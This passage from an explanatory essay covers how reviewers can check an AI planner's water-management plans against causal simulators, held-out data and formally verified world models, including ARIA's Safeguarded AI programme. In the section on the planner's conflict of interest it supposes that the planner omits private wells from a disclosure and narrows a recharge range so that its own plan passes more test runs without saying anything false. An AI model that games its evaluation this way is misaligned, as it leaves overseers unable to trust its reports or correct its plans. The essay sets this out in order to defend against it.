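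Refitting did better than lock-in would suggest because the simulator had the right structure. A single hidden factor, the level of demand, governed the results at every order size, so sales at one size gave information about the others. Adding a correct link to the water simulator could help in the same way, by making old soil and rainfall records relevant to the effect of flooding. The simulator was less useful for choosing among trials. In the case shown in the table, picking trials at random from the same menu worked as well as ranking them by the simulator's predicted gain. This result comes from one invented system, but it gives reviewers some reason to look for missing links where the planner's forecast differs from their simulator's, as well as where their simulator predicts a gain from a trial.

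### The planner's conflict of interest

A planner that shapes the simulator also shapes the test of its own plan. The same incentives that lead it to leave private wells out of a disclosure apply to its criticisms of the simulator, and it can influence the test without saying anything false. For example, it might recommend testing recharge between 15 and 30 units instead of between 0 and 30. Every value in the narrower range is plausible, but if the plan has to close a gap of 20 units, the change raises the share of successful runs from one third to two thirds. Reviewers should set the range themselves, starting at zero and going no higher than independent evidence allows. For instance, flooding the fields with 40 units can't add more than 40 units to the aquifer.

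Reviewers can also ask for criticism before the planner knows the task. If it is reviewing the regional model in general, and has no shortage to solve or plan to defend, it has no more reason to mention recharge than to mention private wells. The reviewers keep its list, and if it later proposes Plan A and cites a link that was missing from the list, they examine that link especially carefully. This protection weakens as planners become more capable, because they can guess the likely task from a simulator full of reservoirs and water prices. The criticism will also be less focused. Reviewers can limit it by asking only for links that could change a listed outcome by more than 2 units under some feasible action.

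A separate critic that has no plan to propose avoids the most direct conflict of interest. To keep it from exaggerating, reviewers can base its reward on how well its version of the simulator predicts data it has not seen. Suppose the reviewers hold back records from ten towns, four of which raised their water prices. In those four, the original simulator's predictions of well levels are off by an average of 12 centimetres, and adding private wells to the simulator reduces the error to 5 centimetres. In the other six, the two versions are equally accurate. The improvement appears only where the proposed mechanism should operate, which is much better evidence for the mechanism than a slightly closer fit everywhere. An invented link would usually increase the error and lower the critic's reward.

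Held-out data protect reviewers only if the model has not seen them. Public records in its training data may already cover all ten towns, so unpublished or future measurements are safer. And if none of the towns has ever flooded its fields, the critic would get the same reward whether it was right or wrong about recharge, until somebody ran a trial.

### Verifying plans against a model built first

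Reviewers can also limit the planner's influence by finishing the model before any plan exists. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes combining an explicit model of the world with a verifier and a safety specification, which defines acceptable effects mathematically. The verifier either proves that an AI system's output meets the specification according to the model, or puts a limit on the probability that it fails to, so reviewers would not have to interpret the planner. The paper's "world model" corresponds to the reviewers' simulator, not to anything inside the planner.

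The guarantee covers only the effects that the model includes. Suppose the specification forbids any plan that takes more than 5 units a year from the aquifer. The reviewers' simulator has no causal path from price to groundwater, so the verifier can prove that Plan B complies. The proof is valid, but in the planner's world model the aquifer still loses 15 units a year. Dalrymple and colleagues require the model to cover every potential effect relevant to the specification, and to overestimate effects where feasible. The guarantee depends on the model meeting this requirement, which the verifier can't check.

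They rank ways of building the model by how much safety each would provide if it worked. A black-box simulator trained on data comes near the bottom. Above it is a machine-learned collection of causal models, which people can test by checking that it gives substantial weight to models from the scientific literature. Causal models that human experts have fully audited rank higher still, even if an AI system helped to write them. Both checks depend heavily on causal links that experts already know, and auditors may find it easier to question a link in the model than to notice a missing one.

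An AI critic could help by going through the absent arrows one by one. A simulator with 30 variables has 870 possible arrows from one variable to another, so if it contains 60, the critic has 810 omissions to consider. One of them is the arrow from price to aquifer. To explain why that arrow might matter, the critic would have to describe how a price could affect groundwater. This could lead it to mention private wells, even though the simulator has no variable for them.

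Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest that modellers specify a set of possible human responses instead of predicting one, and have the verifier check the plan against every response in the set. If households facing a higher price may take water from any source they can reach, the verifier would find that Plan B can drain the aquifer, without anybody having to predict that people will drill. However, the verifier would wrongly reject more plans, because some of the permitted responses will never happen. Somebody also still has to list groundwater among the sources.

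The guarantee can also account for doubt about the model. If the model has at most a 1 percent chance of going wrong each week, a plan that the verifier has proved safe for 52 weeks should be safe with a probability of at least 0.99⁵², or about 59 percent. But the reviewers would need a defensible estimate of that weekly chance, and the hardest part to estimate is the risk from causal links missing from the model.

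Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that an AI system able to carry out complicated plans reliably would itself be evidence that accurate models are possible. That is a reason to ask the planner for help, but the planner's knowledge makes the proof safer only once it is in the explicit model. If the planner supplies that knowledge while proposing a plan, it again has a conflict of interest. Reviewers could freeze the model before planning begins and accept later additions only as links that can be switched on and off, with ranges the reviewers choose.

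### The state of ARIA's programme

The Safeguarded AI programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, originally planned to combine scientific models and mathematical proofs in a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. Part of the programme was to use advanced AI to help experts build mathematical models of complex real-world systems, which is close to what the reviewers of a water plan need.

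ARIA has since changed direction. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that he had stopped selecting a dedicated machine-learning team because general AI models were improving faster than he had expected, and he thought they would soon acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. The programme moved the £18 million intended for that work into tools for writing and checking formal models and proofs. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, it also dropped a planned second funding call for systems that combine software with physical processes, and turned to cybersecurity.

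In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme thesis she published as its new director in May 2026, Ammann adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. She still names scientific modelling, such as of climate, epidemics and ecology, as an important area for later work, and lists water operations as a possible application. She also expects that as AI systems take over the search for proofs, trust will come to depend on the specifications and assumptions behind those proofs. The programme, which is due to end in late 2027, therefore seeks tools that help people find hidden assumptions.

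Ammann suggests that in fields where the causal structure is uncertain, verification may have to shift from checking correctness to checking consistency. A consistency check would catch a water model whose equations contradict each other, but it would not catch the missing private wells in the reviewers' simulator, because leaving them out contradicts nothing else in the model.
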